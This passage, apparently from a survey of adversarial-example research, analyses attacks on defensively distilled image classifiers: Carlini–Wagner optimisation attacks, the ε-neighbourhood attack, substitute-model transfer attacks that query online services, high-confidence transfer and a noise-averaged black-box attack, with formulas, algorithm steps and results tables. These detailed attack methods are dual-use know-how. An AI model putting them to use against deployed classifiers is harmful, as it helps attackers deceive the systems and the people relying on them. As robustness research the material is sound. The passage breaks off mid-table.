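Gradient descent works poorly for L0 and L∞, so they needed different methods. The L0 version runs the L2 attack repeatedly. After each run it estimates how much each pixel's change contributed to lowering the loss, then restores the pixel that contributed least and freezes it. It stops when the L2 attack can no longer succeed with the remaining pixels. The saliency map attack does the reverse, adding pixels to the set it changes.

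The L∞ norm is hard to minimise by gradient descent because it counts only the largest change. Gradient descent may shrink that change while another grows past it, then swing back and forth between the two. The L∞ version of the attack therefore penalises every change above a threshold τ. Whenever all the changes fall below τ, it lowers τ by 10% and tries again.

### Distances with and without distillation

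Carlini and Wagner ran the three attacks on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, with a random target class for each image. All three succeeded on every image, against both ordinary networks and networks distilled at T = 100. The table gives the average distances on the 0 to 1 scale.

| Measure | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
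| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

On the distilled MNIST network, the L0 attack needed to change about half as many pixels as the repaired saliency map attack (36.4), so the saliency map attack was changing well above the minimum needed.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. This is fair for MNIST, where the distances rose by between 12% and 25%. On CIFAR-10, however, the L2 distance rose by about 80% and the L∞ distance by nearly as much. The changes to the images were still tiny, with the average L∞ distance rising from 3.3 to 5.9 grey levels out of 255, and an attacker who can make a change of 3 grey levels can usually make one of 6. But the increase on CIFAR-10 could reflect a little real robustness, or a chance difference between two training runs.

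They also tested whether a higher temperature pushes adversarial examples further away by training MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and running both the saliency map attack and their own L2 attack on them. The saliency map attack's success fell rapidly as the temperature rose, as in the original experiments. The average distance found by the L2 attack had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). This is the most direct evidence that temperature changed the success of a particular attack rather than the position of the adversarial examples. However, the test covers only MNIST, and distillation had a larger effect on distance on CIFAR-10.

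### The ε-neighbourhood attack

Searching for the best c is slow. Liu and colleagues removed the need for it by dropping the distance term. Their attacker decides in advance how much change to any pixel is acceptable, and then minimises the logit-difference loss inside the ε-neighbourhood of the image. The problem becomes

minimise f(x + δ), subject to −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i.

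Each pixel then has a lowest and a highest permitted value:

a = max(x − ε, 0) and b = min(x + ε, 1)

A tanh substitution again removes the constraints, this time with a and b as the ends of the range:

x′ = ((b − a)/2) · tanh(w) + (b + a)/2

For a pixel of 0.5 and an ε of 0.04, the range is 0.46 to 0.54 and the formula gives 0.04·tanh(w) + 0.5. For a nearly white pixel of 0.98, the range is 0.94 to 1, since it is cut off at 1, and the formula gives 0.03·tanh(w) + 0.97. Adam then searches over w, as in the Carlini–Wagner attack, but runs only once per image.

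Liu and colleagues used the same network architectures as Carlini and Wagner. They took 1,000 images from each dataset and targeted all nine wrong classes for each MNIST and CIFAR-10 image. On ordinary networks, the attack reached 100% success at an ε of 50 grey levels on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10. They also tested an undistilled network on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, with ten random targets per image. The attack reached 100% success on ImageNet at an ε of 2 and more than 70% at an ε of 1.

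They then attacked CIFAR-10 networks distilled at a range of temperatures up to 100. Success was nearly 100% for most of these once ε exceeded about 9, compared with 7 for the undistilled network. Carlini and Wagner's figures differ in size but also show that distilled CIFAR-10 networks need somewhat larger changes, by only a few grey levels. The two sets of figures measure different things, since 7 and 9 are limits at which almost every attempt succeeds, while Carlini and Wagner's 3.3 and 5.9 are averages of the changes an attack made.

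The next table compares the ε-neighbourhood attack with the L2 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack when both succeed every time. Distances are on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Dataset and ε | Largest pixel change: ε-neighbourhood | Largest pixel change: Carlini–Wagner | L2 distance: ε-neighbourhood | L2 distance: Carlini–Wagner | Seconds per image: ε-neighbourhood | Seconds per image: Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
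| MNIST, 52 | 48.1 | 146.4 | 778.2 | 532.5 | 0.53 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 5.6 | 11.6 | 194.5 | 107.6 | 0.07 | 1.18 |
| ImageNet, 2 | 1.5 | 12.1 | 363.5 | 384.0 | 4.27 | 79.80 |

Liu and colleagues do not specify whether the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks in this comparison were distilled, and the distances don't show which they were. Converted to the 0 to 1 scale, the Carlini–Wagner L2 distances are 2.09 and 0.42, which fall between the averages that Carlini and Wagner reported for ordinary and distilled networks.

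On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the ε-neighbourhood attack spreads its changes over many pixels, so its largest change is smaller than the Carlini–Wagner attack's but its total change is greater, as expected from attacks that limit different things. On ImageNet, it also had the smaller L2 distance, even though the Carlini–Wagner attack minimises L2 distance. Liu and colleagues think this is because the search for c does not always find a good value.

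The L∞ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack would give a fairer comparison of largest changes. Its averages, converted to grey levels, were 41 for the ordinary MNIST network and 46 for the distilled one, and 3.3 and 5.9 for the corresponding CIFAR-10 networks. The ε-neighbourhood attack's figures, 48.1 for MNIST and 5.6 for CIFAR-10, are not clearly better.

Its main advantage is speed. It was about 4 times as fast on MNIST, 17 times on CIFAR-10 and 19 times on ImageNet. At the smallest ε that gives 100% success, the optimiser may need a while to find a solution, but the runtime falls steeply if the attacker raises ε slightly to allow a larger distance. Measuring robustness takes longer because the attack stops once it finds a solution inside the box, even if a closer one exists. Finding the smallest workable ε therefore requires running the attack with several values, which would use up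 part of the time saved on c.

### Whether simple gradient steps were enough

Katzir and Elovici (2019) report that targeted attacks much simpler than the Carlini–Wagner attack, some of them older, also get past defensive distillation. They dispute the Carlini–Wagner attack's reputation as the sophisticated method that finally defeated the defence.

They were following up an observation by Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. Ross and Doshi-Velez distilled networks at T = 50 on MNIST, photographs of house numbers, and a set of letters. On the distilled MNIST and letter networks, the fast gradient sign method usually left the images unchanged because the gradients had vanished. But the distilled networks were about as vulnerable as undefended ones to the targeted version, which for digits aimed to have each image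 classified as the next digit up. The distilled networks had larger gradients for the targeted loss than any other network in the study.

In their two-digit experiment, Katzir and Elovici plotted both logits of the test images before and after each attack. The untargeted gradient sign method failed and the targeted one succeeded, both in single-step and multi-step form. The Carlini–Wagner attack also succeeded. The difference between the targeted and untargeted results surprised them. They had assumed the two kinds of attack would be practically equivalent, because with only two classes, leaving one means entering the other.

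In exact arithmetic they are. Let class 1 be correct and class 2 the target. Every attack discussed so far then follows the same direction, ∇ₓ(Z₂ − Z₁), and they differ only in the factor that multiplies it:

| What the attack follows | Factor | Value when the softmax saturates |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for the correct label (untargeted gradient sign) | F₂ | 0 |
| Probability of the target class (saliency map) | F₁ · F₂ | 0 |
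| Cross-entropy for the target label (targeted gradient sign) | F₁ | 1 |
| Logit difference (Carlini–Wagner, ε-neighbourhood) | 1 | 1 |

The gradient sign method ignores the size of the gradient, so its two versions produce different images only because the computer rounds F₂ to zero but not F₁.

The table also explains why the saliency map attack fails even though it is targeted. Katzir and Elovici attribute this exception to the part of the attack that lowers the correct class's probability, because its gradient vanishes. But the derivative of the target's own probability vanishes too, whereas in the targeted cross-entropy the logarithm cancels the small factor F₂. Success therefore depends on whether a vanishing probability multiplies the gradient, which can happen in a targeted attack too.

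For the same reason, it is misleading to call distillation effective against untargeted attacks, as Katzir and Elovici do. Distillation stops attackers who follow the cross-entropy for the correct label, but an attacker who will accept any wrong label can pick one and run a targeted attack.

The two-digit results are plots of logits without success rates, so they do not show how often the simple attacks work or how small the changes can be. They also conflict with the results of Carlini and Wagner, whose gradient sign method found no adversarial examples on distilled networks even though it was targeted. Rounding may explain this failure, as it may for L-BFGS, but not why the method still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T.

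Even without a defence, a single gradient sign step is a weak targeted attack. On Carlini and Wagner's ordinary networks, it reached a random target for 42% of MNIST images and 51% of CIFAR-10 images. Repeated small steps reached the target for every image, with average L∞ distances of 0.19 on MNIST and 0.014 on CIFAR-10, close to the Carlini–Wagner attack's 0.16 and 0.013. So a simple iterative method can do nearly as well once its gradients are usable. L-BFGS, the early targeted attack that had failed on distilled networks, also worked when Carlini and Wagner gave it the logit-difference loss. Changing the loss did more to break the defence than the elaborate optimisation, which mainly kept the distances small.

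The choice of loss still matters for newer defences. Yu and colleagues ran the same untargeted attack with different losses on a range of defended networks. One CIFAR-10 network's measured accuracy under attack was 79.12% with cross-entropy, 40.07% with the logit difference, and 40.12% with cross-entropy on rescaled logits. On every other network they tested, the rescaled cross-entropy was slightly stronger than the logit difference, perhaps because the logit difference uses only two logits at a time. Rescaling by the logit gap serves the same purpose as dividing by T, but the attacker does not need to know the temperature.

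In *Gradients Cannot Be Tamed*, the journal version of their paper, Katzir and Elovici (2021) argue much more broadly that blocking targeted attacks would make the network unable to learn. Their reason is that a targeted attack computes the loss gradient just as training does, but treats the wrong label as correct.

This holds for defences that try to remove the gradient, but a defence can also leave the gradient intact and make it less useful to the attacker. If no image in the ε-neighbourhood has the target label, an attacker can follow an accurate gradient to the edge of that neighbourhood and still fail. The 2019 version of the paper suggests looking for ways to obstruct a network's ability to learn after training has finished. Such a method would leave the adversarial examples in place unless it also moved the boundaries between classes.

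## Transfer attacks from substitute and undefended models

An attacker who cannot see a distilled model's logits can compute gradients on another network and try the resulting images on the distilled one. These transfer attacks work because networks trained for the same task tend to make the same mistakes. In 2016, researchers ran two such attacks against distilled MNIST networks. One attacker had only a few images but could query the target for labels. The other sent no queries but had half of the MNIST training set.

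### Training a substitute on the target's labels

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues assume an attacker who can send any image to the target but sees only the predicted class. The attacker trains a substitute model on these labels, then runs an ordinary gradient attack on it. The attacker can't make a perfect copy by querying every possible image, because there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible MNIST images. The team also tried random images made of Gaussian noise, but the substitutes failed to learn from them.

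Their method starts from a few realistic images and works outwards:

1. Collect a small seed set, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture that suits the task.
3. Query the target for the label of each new image.
4. Train the substitute from scratch on all the labelled images.
5. Create one new image from each existing one and return to step 3.

The new images come from the formula

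x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ F_label(x))

where F_label is the substitute's output for the class that the target assigned to x, and λ is usually 0.1. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by 0.1 in the direction that raises this output. The idea is to spend queries in directions where the output changes quickly, because the substitute needs more examples there to match the target.

With a positive λ, each step makes the image a stronger example of its own class. Papernot's team got better substitutes by reversing the sign of λ every few rounds. They thought this might help because repeated steps in one direction push pixels past black or white, where they have to be clipped. Another possible reason is that reversed steps lead towards the class boundary, which the substitute has to learn.

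The image set doubles each round, so n seeds and ρ rounds require n·2^ρ queries. With 100 seeds and six rounds, that is 6,400 queries. Reservoir sampling, a way to draw a fixed number of items at random from a list of unknown length, slows this growth. After the first σ rounds, the attacker creates new images from only k randomly chosen ones per round, and the total becomes n·2^σ + k·(ρ − σ). Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow use the same method in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016). The table shows the totals for n = 100, σ = 3 and k = 400.

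| Rounds | Queries when every image is extended | Queries with reservoir sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 800 | 800 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 3,600 |

The team tested the reduction in queries on MNIST classifiers they had trained through Amazon's and Google's online services. Cutting the queries from 6,400 to 2,000, with the sign of λ alternating, lowered the attack's success rate from 96.78% to 95.68% on Amazon's model and from 97.17% to 91.57% on Google's. The substitutes were neural networks, and any wrong label counted as a success.

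The attacker also queries the target only while building the substitute, which can then be used to alter any number of images. In these tests the team altered 10,000 images, so even 6,400 queries came to less than one per image.

An inaccurate substitute can still produce adversarial images that transfer to the target. In a test on a third service, MetaMind, the team used 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad as seeds. After six rounds, the substitute recognised only 67% of the MNIST test images, yet MetaMind's network misclassified 78.72% of the images made by running the fast gradient sign method on this substitute at ε = 0.3. With 150 real MNIST images as seeds, the substitute's accuracy was 81.20% and the attack's success rate was 84.24%.

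The substitute's architecture matters more. Papernot and colleagues tried nine substitutes against a network of their own at ε = 0.4. Attacks succeeded 75.74% of the time when the substitute had the target's architecture, and between 43.48% and 65.95% of the time with the others. The three weakest substitutes had no convolutional layers, which detect the same small pattern anywhere in an image. A poor guess at the architecture reduced the attacker's successes by up to about two-fifths, though the researchers called the effect limited.

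### The attack on distilled networks

None of the three services offered defensive distillation, so Papernot and colleagues distilled their own MNIST networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. They ran the fast gradient sign method directly on each network, then on a substitute trained with that network's labels. The direct attack failed, but the attack through the substitute succeeded at every temperature.

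They plotted the success rates against ε but gave no exact figures in the text. When they attacked an undefended network of the same architecture, a substitute that also had this architecture succeeded 22.35% of the time at ε = 0.25, 75.74% at 0.4 and 85.22% at 0.5. If the distilled networks were about as easy to fool, the attacker had to change pixels by around 100 grey levels to succeed on most images.

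Saturation gives no protection here because it doesn't change the labels, which are all the attacker reads. The attacker trains the substitute on these labels at an ordinary temperature, so the substitute's gradients don't vanish. Papernot's team gave much the same explanation for the result.

The substitute's gradients also have to point in a useful direction on the target. To check this on undefended networks, the team recorded the sign of the loss gradient at every pixel of the MNIST test images for both the substitute and the target. A chi-squared test, which measures how far the matches between signs depart from chance, gave scores between 61,403 and 88,813 for the substitutes and 596 for random signs. The signs agreed most often in the centre of the image, where the digit is, and agreement grew as the substitute went through more rounds.

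The test shows that the gradients are related, but the size of the score is a poor guide to how well attacks transfer. The substitute that shared the target's architecture had the lowest score, yet its examples transferred best.

Transfer attacks do not defeat every defence. The same paper tested adversarial training, in which the defender adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. The table gives the success rates of the fast gradient sign method on two networks trained this way.

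| ε in training | ε in the attack | Direct attack | Through a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

Training with the smaller ε, like distillation, left a network that was easier to fool through a substitute than directly. With the larger ε, the substitute gave the attacker little or no advantage. Papernot and colleagues concluded that resistance to very small changes can be a form of gradient masking, and that defenders should aim to resist larger ones.

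A failed transfer attack is weaker evidence about a model's robustness than a successful one, because the substitute may be poor. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) describes a "grey-box" substitute attack, in which the attacker knows somewhat more about the target than in a black-box attack. Against a defence called RFN, it succeeded 2 to 3.4 times as often as the 2016 method at the same distortion.

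### High-confidence examples from an undefended network

Carlini and Wagner attacked a distilled network without querying it. To make their adversarial examples more likely to transfer, they raised the confidence parameter κ, which sets how far the target class's logit must exceed the other logits on the attacker's own network.

Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training data, and tested adversarial examples made for the first network on the second. With two undefended networks, the success rate rose steadily with the attack's confidence parameter κ and levelled off near 100% at about κ = 20. When they distilled the second network at T = 100, the rate reached 100% only at κ = 40.

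Leads this large are extreme for an undefended network. A logit lead of 20 means the network assigns the target class about 500 million times the probability of the runner-up. The logits of Carlini and Wagner's ordinary network were normally only a few units in size, so a lead of 40 is far outside their range.

Carlini and Wagner did not report how much the images had to change. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, repeated the experiment and measured this. They also tested their own attack, EAD, which adds a penalty on the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels:

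minimise c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

With β = 0, this is the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack. With a positive β, each optimisation step shrinks the change to each pixel by β and sets any change smaller than β to zero, so the attack alters fewer pixels.

The next table gives their results for random target classes on an MNIST network distilled at T = 100. The distances, on the 0 to 1 scale, are averages over the examples that transferred. The EAD columns use the version that picks the example with the smallest combined L1 and L2 penalty.

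| κ | Carlini–Wagner success | Carlini–Wagner L2 | EAD success | EAD L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 1.03 | 0.6% | 0.81 |
| 10 | 6.5% | 2.00 | 8.4% | 1.99 |
| 20 | 44.4% | 3.32 | 37.0% | 2.99 |
| 30 | 78.1% | 4.15 | 76.3% | 3.91 |
| 40 | 87.4% | 4.98 | 95.2% | 4.81 |
| 50 | 80.6% | 5.64 | 98.6% | 5.76 |
| 60 | 67.9% | 6.40 | 90.0% | 6.42 |

Transfer attacks on distilled networks need larger distortions than direct attacks. When Chen and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack directly on a network distilled at T = 100, it reached random targets with an average L2 distance of 2.30. The best transfer result for the same attack took more than twice that distance and still failed on one image in eight. At κ = 40, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.92, so in a typical example at least one pixel went almost from black to white or the reverse.

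Changes of this size may alter the digit itself. Papernot and McDaniel inspected MNIST examples by eye and found that beyond an L2 distance of about 5, the correct digit starts to disappear or the wrong one becomes faintly visible. The average distance at κ = 40 is just below this threshold, which means many of the successful examples must exceed it.

Success falls again at the highest values of κ. Chen and colleagues think this is because the optimiser sometimes cannot find any image with such a large lead, which leaves nothing to transfer. The distances at κ = 0 are short because they come from the few images that were easy to push over the boundary. The same attack needed an average distance of 1.97 to reach its targets on the undefended network.

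The attacker succeeds more often if any wrong digit is acceptable. When Chen and colleagues counted only the easiest of the nine wrong classes for each image, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded 92.9% of the time at κ = 20, with an average L2 distance of 2.67, and every time from κ = 35 to 60. This may explain why Carlini and Wagner reached 100% at κ = 40 while Chen and colleagues got 87.4% with random targets. But an attacker may need up to nine queries to find out which of the nine images works.

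In the same test, less than 2% of the examples made with repeated gradient steps for random targets transferred. Chen and colleagues had searched for the smallest ε that fooled the undefended network on each image, so these examples were only just across its decision boundary. Papernot's team had used a fixed, large ε, which took many images well past the boundary. A good attack for measuring robustness finds the nearest adversarial example, which is the kind that transfers worst.

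The two 2016 attacks suit different situations. A substitute is useful when the attacker has little data but can get labels from an online service. High-confidence transfer works even if the attacker can't query the target first, but it requires enough data to train a good network. Carlini and Wagner's attacker also had a network of the same design as the target and images from the same collection.

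### What a transferred example proves

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues drew a general conclusion in *SoK*, their 2016 survey of machine-learning security. A defence that hinders the search for adversarial examples without correcting the wrong predictions remains open to transfer attacks. For defensive distillation, the argument has four steps:

1. The attacker makes an image x′ on another network, without using the distilled model's gradients.
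2. The distilled model classifies the original image x correctly and x′ wrongly.
3. The distilled model therefore has an adversarial example at least as close to x as x′ is.
4. A direct attack that was allowed to change the image by the same amount, and found nothing, failed because of its search.

The fourth step depends on the two attacks having the same perturbation limit. The test by Papernot's team meets this condition because both versions of the fast gradient sign method take one step of size ε from the same image. The steps differ only in direction, so both results lie in the same ε-neighbourhood.

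The high-confidence test is harder to compare with the direct attacks of 2015. The saliency map attack could change at most 112 pixels, and a transferred example with a small L2 distance might change more. L-BFGS is a better comparison because it has no such limit and also tries to keep the L2 distance small. It made no progress on distilled networks.

A wrong label for x′ is weak evidence of transfer if the distilled model already misclassifies x, or if x′ no longer looks like the original digit. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that large distortions make transfer look more successful than it is. It recommends untargeted tests at ε = 4/255, using only images that every model in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack. The limit in the MetaMind test, ε = 0.3, is about 19 times as large. The recommended limit would be too strict for MNIST,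 because handwritten digits stay recognizable under much larger changes than photographs do, but the warning about large distortions still applies to both the MetaMind test and the high-confidence examples.

Transfer also does not prove that distillation leaves the size of the smallest adversarial change the same. A transferred example gives only an upper limit on that size, and usually a loose one. Transfer to the distilled network needed κ = 40, compared with 20 for an undefended one, which could mean that the distilled network's boundaries are further from the images. It could also mean that the boundaries are in different places, so adversarial examples transfer less well.

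Direct attacks measure the distance better. Chen and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack on networks distilled at eleven temperatures, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives the average distance to a random target for some of these networks.

| Network | MNIST, L2 | CIFAR-10, L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1.97 | 0.39 |
| T = 1 | 1.94 | 0.36 |
| T = 10 | 2.18 | 0.45 |
| T = 50 | 2.11 | 0.56 |
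| T = 100 | 2.30 | 0.61 |

Across all eleven temperatures, the correlation between temperature and distance is about 0.46 on MNIST and 0.85 on CIFAR-10. With so few networks, the MNIST correlation could easily be due to chance, and Carlini and Wagner found no correlation on that dataset. The CIFAR-10 correlation is much less likely to be due to chance and suggests that higher temperatures push adversarial examples somewhat further away on that dataset, although the attack might also be less precise when the logits are large.

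The gain is small in practice. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 distance of 0.61 changes each value by about 3 grey levels, compared with about 2 for the undefended network. The attack succeeded on at least 99.9% of images at every temperature. All the transfer tests described here used MNIST, so they don't show whether the extra distance on CIFAR-10 makes transfer harder.

### The extended defence

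Papernot and McDaniel designed their 2017 extension of defensive distillation to withstand transfer attacks as well as direct ones. It replaces the teacher's probabilities with a label that has only two non-zero entries:

- correct class: 1 − α·σ(x)/σ_max
- outlier class: α·σ(x)/σ_max

Here σ(x) is the first network's uncertainty about the training image x. It is the sum of the variances of the network's logits over 20 passes with random neurons switched off. The largest value for any image is σ_max, and α, which Papernot and McDaniel set to 0.9, controls the weight given to this uncertainty.

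An image with a third of the maximum uncertainty gets 0.7 for its correct class and 0.3 for the outlier class. Once the uncertainty exceeds about 56% of the maximum, the outlier class gets the larger share, and the second network learns to reject a genuine image. Adversarial examples, which lie away from the training data, are meant to end up in the outlier class too. These labels don't show which digits resemble each other, information that Papernot's team had considered important in the original defence.

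The extension also adds a term to the training loss to handle smaller changes. This term seems meant to widen the correct class's lead over the other digits. As printed, though, the formula is constant unless a wrong digit's logit exceeds the correct digit's by more than 40, so it probably contains a misprint.

For the black-box tests, Papernot and McDaniel gave the attacker a network with the same architecture and training data as the target. They made adversarial examples with the fast gradient method, the saliency map attack and a Carlini–Wagner-style optimisation attack, once on an undefended network and once on a network with the new defence. An example failed if the target assigned it to its original class or the outlier class.

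The transferred examples fooled the target about as often as examples made directly on it, and the target was slightly more likely to reject them as outliers. Papernot and McDaniel report these rates only in graphs. For comparison, direct attacks on an undefended network succeeded 90.8% of the time with the fast gradient method, 92.2% with the saliency map and 96.0% with the optimisation attack. Against the defended network, the direct optimisation attack could still succeed at κ between 2 and 2.5.

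Direct and transferred attacks gave similar results, which is reasonable evidence against gradient masking, since the original defence stopped the direct attack but failed against the transferred one. The examples from the undefended network matter most because that network has no outlier class, so its gradients lead to real digits. In an untargeted attack on the defended network, the gradient may lead into the outlier class instead of towards another digit.

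The defense lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about one percentage point, which raised the error rate by about 70%. The model assigned less than 1% of ordinary images to the outlier class.

No published attack seems to target the extended defence. Two surveys, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) and *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022), describe it without mentioning one. Researchers may have had little reason to attack it because the inventors' own evaluation was so limited.

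The outlier class came partly from *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), in which Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues trained the extra class on adversarial examples. They reported that it also resisted transfer attacks, whether or not the attacker's substitute had an outlier class. But Chen and colleagues list that paper among proposals for detecting adversarial examples, and note that ten detection methods had failed against the Carlini–Wagner attack. The extended defence trains its outlier class on uncertainty rather than adversarial examples, so those failures do not show whether it would withstand an attack designed for it.

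## The region-based attack

An attacker without a substitute network can still attack a distilled model using its outputs. If these include the probability of every class, they contain almost the same information as the logits. In November 2017, Liu and colleagues used this fact to turn their white-box ε-neighbourhood attack into a black-box one, in which the attacker can submit any image and read the full list of probabilities but not the logits.

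The attack adds random noise to the image at every step, so it searches a region around the image instead of a single point. Despite the similar name, the attack is largely unrelated to region-based classification, a defence that labels an image by majority vote over random points around it.

### From probabilities to logit differences

The white-box attack minimises the gap between the largest other logit and the target's logit. It needs only differences between logits, and an attacker can compute those from the probabilities. The logarithm of the softmax is

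log Fᵢ(x) = Zᵢ(x) − log(exp(Z₁(x)) + … + exp(Zₘ(x)))

The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels in any difference:

log Fᵢ(x) − log Fⱼ(x) = Zᵢ(x) − Zⱼ(x)

For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give log probabilities of about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Each is 2.41 below its logit, so the differences between them are unchanged.

The attacker cannot recover the logits themselves, because the term that cancels is unknown and varies from image to image. This is a problem for *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020), which copies a model through queries and needs each logit separately. An attack that uses only the differences between logits avoids this problem.

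Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the logits in their loss with log probabilities:

L(x′) = max( max{log Fᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − log Fₜ(x′), −κ )

In exact arithmetic, this loss has the same value and gradient as the white-box loss at every image, whatever the distillation temperature, so the black-box attack should succeed as often as the white-box one.

*ZOO* (2017), which describes an attack that estimates gradients from queries, had introduced this loss three months earlier for undefended networks. It explains that a well-trained network often assigns nearly all of the probability to one class, and that the logarithm reduces this dominance while keeping the classes in order. Distillation makes this imbalance extreme. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) reports that other query-based attacks use the same cancellation.

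### Why the same loss fails on a distilled model

The identity holds only if the computer can store the probabilities. In the earlier example, the logits are 300, 120 and 40 and the third class is the target, so the white-box loss is 260. The target's probability is about 10⁻¹¹³, which rounds to zero in single precision. Its logarithm is then minus infinity, so the loss computed from the probabilities is infinite.

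Liu and colleagues found that the loss started at infinity, so they added a small constant to every probability to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. They do not give the constant's value. The next table shows the effect of adding 10⁻¹⁰ in a hypothetical two-class network.

| Logit gap | White-box loss | Log-probability loss, single precision | Same loss with 10⁻¹⁰ added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 | 260 | infinite | 23.03 |
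| 130 | 130 | infinite | 23.03 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 23.03 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 19.95 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10.00 |

The constant keeps the loss finite but makes it flat when the gap is large. If an attacker halves the gap from 260 to 130, the loss stays at 23.03. It starts to fall only at a gap of about 23, when the target's probability is no longer tiny compared with the constant.

The constant can nearly eliminate the gradient even when the computer can represent the target's probability. At a gap of 50, that probability is about 2 × 10⁻²², which single precision can represent, so the plain log-probability loss would have worked. Adding the constant shrinks the gradient by a factor of about 500 billion. Adam usually works with small gradients because it divides each one by a running average of its recent size. But it also adds a small number, typically 10⁻⁸, to the divisor, so its steps are very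 small when the gradients are much smaller than that.

This probably explains why the black-box loss settled at a positive number after a few iterations when Liu and colleagues ran it on distilled networks without noise. A positive final loss means the attack failed.

Double precision would avoid much of the problem, since it can store the probability of 10⁻¹¹³ in the example above. But the attacker does not control how the attacked model computes or reports its probabilities. If an online service rounds them to four decimal places, the target class's probability becomes zero once the gap exceeds about 10, which can happen on an ordinary network too.

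### The algorithm

The attacker chooses an image, a target class, a limit ε, a noise level σ and a maximum number of steps. Each step then has four parts:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of the current image.
2. Compute the loss at the noisy image.
3. Use Adam to find a small change that lowers this loss.
4. Apply the change to the image without the noise, and return to step 1.

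The attack stops when the loss is no longer positive or when the attack reaches its step limit. The noise changes only the point at which the attack measures the loss. Each step draws new noise and discards the old, so the final adversarial example includes Adam's updates but none of the noise.

The printed pseudocode differs from this description because it creates the noisy image but then computes the loss at x, so the noise would have no effect. This is probably an error, since Liu and colleagues state in the accompanying text that they compute the loss at the noisy image, and their results depend strongly on the noise level. The pseudocode also leaves unclear whether the attack checks for success on the clean image or the noisy one.

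They write that the noise moves the image "slightly", but the amounts they used are large. Their best noise level on a model distilled at T = 5 was σ = 0.4. With pixels between 0 and 1, that is a standard deviation of 102 grey levels. The L2 size of such noise is about σ times the square root of the number of input values:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| L2 size of the noise at σ = 0.4 | 11.2 | 22.2 |
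| Average L2 distance of Carlini and Wagner's attack at T = 100 | 2.2 | 0.60 |

The noisy MNIST image is therefore about five times as far from the original as a typical adversarial example, and the noisy CIFAR-10 image is 37 times as far. Random noise is much less likely to change the label than an adversarial change of the same size, but many of the noisy images would look badly degraded. Many of their pixels would also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and Liu and colleagues do not mention clipping them.

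### A barrier or an average

They explain geometrically why noise helps. They picture the image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, surrounded by the boundary of its class. In this picture, distillation turns the boundary into an "iron wall", so the point can move freely inside its region but cannot cross the edge. Noise moves the point to a new position with its own wall, which encloses some area outside the old one. The attack can then move the point into that area, escaping the original wall.

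This explanation conflicts with other results in the same paper, where the white-box ε-neighbourhood attack crossed the boundaries of distilled CIFAR-10 networks nearly every time with changes of about 9 grey levels or slightly more. A network's label depends only on the image it receives, so a boundary cannot block an image when the attack starts from one point and let the same image through when it starts from another. The algorithm also discards the noise after each step, so the noise does not itself move the image.

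A plainer explanation is that the attack minimises an average of the loss over a region. With ξ standing for the noise, the averaged loss and its gradient are

L_σ(x) = average over ξ of L(x + ξ)

∇L_σ(x) = average over ξ of ∇L(x + ξ)

The gradient of L is practically zero at a saturated image, but the average also includes noisy copies of the image, some of which are less saturated. The gradients at these copies still point towards the target class, so the average does too.

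Mathematicians used this technique before anyone applied it to adversarial examples. *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* (2011) uses it to minimise functions with sharp corners, where ordinary gradients can be unreliable. *Revisiting Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves the second formula for functions that can have many separate valleys, as a network's loss does, but with a slightly different kind of noise.

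*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) defines a loss averaged over Gaussian noise and optimizes it directly. At each step, it averages the gradients at several noisy copies of the image, then moves every pixel by a fixed amount based on the sign of the averaged gradient. The region-based attack uses only one noisy copy per step. This can still work because Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients, so the averaging happens over many steps.

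If the averaging explanation is right, the attack should also work less well as the temperature T rises. Suppose an image would have a logit gap of 10 on an ordinary network, and the noise changes that gap by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2.5. If distillation multiplies both numbers by T and the loss is flat above a gap of 23, a noisy copy is useful only when its gap falls below 23.

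| Temperature | Gap at the image | Standard deviation due to noise | Noisy copies with a gap below 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 12.5 | 1 in 65 |
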